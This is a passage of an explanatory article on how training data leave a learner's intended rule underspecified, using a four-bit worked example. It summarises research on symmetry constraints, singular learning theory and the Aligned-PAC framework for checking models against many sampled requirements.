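| Changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0 | 6 | Both |
| Swapping the first two bits never changes the label | 16 | AND |
| Both of these constraints | 1 | AND |

A labelled input from another distribution helps only if the two rules disagree on it. Both rules label 0000 as 0, but they disagree on 0100. If all 16 strings are equally likely in the new distribution, the rules disagree on a quarter of its inputs, so 11 random labelled inputs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disagreement.

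An *intervention* changes one part of an example and leaves the rest alone. The learner could take 1100, which has the label 1, set its first bit to 0 and observe the new label. If the label becomes 0, the AND rule is right, and if it stays 1, the second-bit rule is right. The same change to 1000 would not distinguish the two rules. With physical data, the intervention has to change what the bit records. If the first bit is a temperature sensor's reading, overwriting the stored reading does not show what would happen if the temperature changed.

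Constraints on the class need no new labels, but they have to come from knowledge of the task. The restriction in the fourth row of the table, which is the kind Singh and Castillo used, eliminates 250 functions but leaves both rules. The symmetry constraint in the fifth row selects the AND rule. If the second-bit rule is the true one, this selection is wrong, and the error could not be detected from any label from the training source.

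Abbe and colleagues tested a softer symmetry constraint on transformers. The label was a sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits arranged in a circle, and the first three bits were never all −1 in training. Without the constraint, the transformer's squared error was 8.14, close to the 8 that the minimum-degree interpolator would have over all strings. Adding a penalty for changing the output when the bits were reordered cut the error to 0.95, even though this constraint was only approximately correct. The penalty covered every reordering, but the true function is unchanged only by some of them, such as rotating the circle.

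### What training data leave open

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to AI alignment, which it defines as ensuring that a system is trying to do what a person wants. Most alignment methods change the data a model learns from. But two networks can perform equally well on that data, compute their answers in different ways and behave differently in new situations. The paper concludes that tests of behaviour can't provide enough assurance, and that researchers need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure.

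They add that a learner may prefer the wrong solution even when the data favour the right one. Their argument uses *singular learning theory*, which describes how Bayesian learners weigh accuracy against complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher average loss than a complex one. After n examples, the evidence for the complex solution is n times the difference in loss, while the evidence for the simple one is ln n times the difference in complexity. If the loss differs by 0.001 per example and the complexity by 10, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has about 117,000 examples.

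When two solutions tie exactly, the difference in loss is zero and only the second term remains. The learner then becomes more confident in the simpler solution as it sees more data, according to the same formula, even though no example is evidence against the other. The formula describes Bayesian learning, and ordinary training may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, consistent with the theory.

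The argument that equal scores can hide different behaviour seems right, but that doesn't make understanding a network's internal structure the only remedy. In the worked example, one label is enough if the input is chosen well. Choosing that input is difficult, and inspecting the network could help by revealing that it ignores the first bit. This would show which rule the network had learned, but someone would still have to know, or find out, which rule was intended.

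### Sampling requirements as well as examples

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats unstated intentions as a sampling problem. Its Aligned-PAC framework replaces a single training objective with many requirements, called *proxies*. Each proxy has its own loss function, distribution of examples and maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely it imitates human driving on ordinary roads, and another how often it crashes in rare hazards. Exceeding the requirement on one proxy can't compensate for failing another. The learner is given only a sample of the proxies, and the aim is to violate as few as possible in the larger population they come from.

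In the worked example, one proxy could use strings that begin with 1 and another could use strings that begin with 0. If the AND rule is the intended one, the second-bit rule gets every input right on the first proxy and half of them wrong on the second.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many proxies are enough to check a finished model. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wants to detect a model that exceeds the acceptable loss by more than 0.1 on more than 1 per cent of proxies:

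1. Draw 600 proxies at random and test the model on 35 new examples from each. Accept it only if its average loss is acceptable on every proxy.
2. If the model's true loss on a proxy is too high by more than 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives at least an even chance that 35 examples reveal the failure.
3. If more than 1 per cent of proxies have such failures, each draw reveals one with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent. The chance that the model passes all 600 tests is then below 5 per cent.

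This takes 21,000 examples regardless of the model's size, because the model is fixed before the evaluation starts. The test may also reject a good model by chance, and often will if the model's true loss is exactly at the limit.

It takes more data to estimate how much worse a model does on the whole population of proxies than on its training proxies. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this gap as the average squared excess of the loss over the limit. Small samples bias the estimate upwards, because a model exactly at the limit will sometimes appear to exceed it. A simple method estimates the gap to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² proxies and 1/ε examples from each, or 1/ε³ examples in total.

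A second method tests many proxies on very few examples and corrects the bias using larger samples from fewer proxies. This reduces the total number of examples to order 1/ε², and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. However, with the constants in the proofs and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the second method needs fewer examples than the simple one only when ε is below about 0.0015. At an ε of 0.1, the simple method needs about 70,000 examples and the second needs millions.

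The framework also includes a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the proxies on which the current model does badly. If some model satisfies essentially all proxies by some margin, and the training procedure can find a nearly optimal model for any weighting of them, then a system that picks one of the trained models at random satisfies every training proxy on average, though individual models may not. With 100 proxies, a usable margin of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires about 24,400 rounds of training. The theorem does not guarantee success on proxies that the learner hasn't seen.

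The main question Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many training proxies would be enough. They also leave open how to choose a population of proxies that represents what people want. They suggest that an AI agent could generate proxies, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model it tests. If the first bit is always 1 in every proxy in the population, the second-bit rule will pass the evaluation however many proxies the evaluator draws, even when people intended the AND rule.
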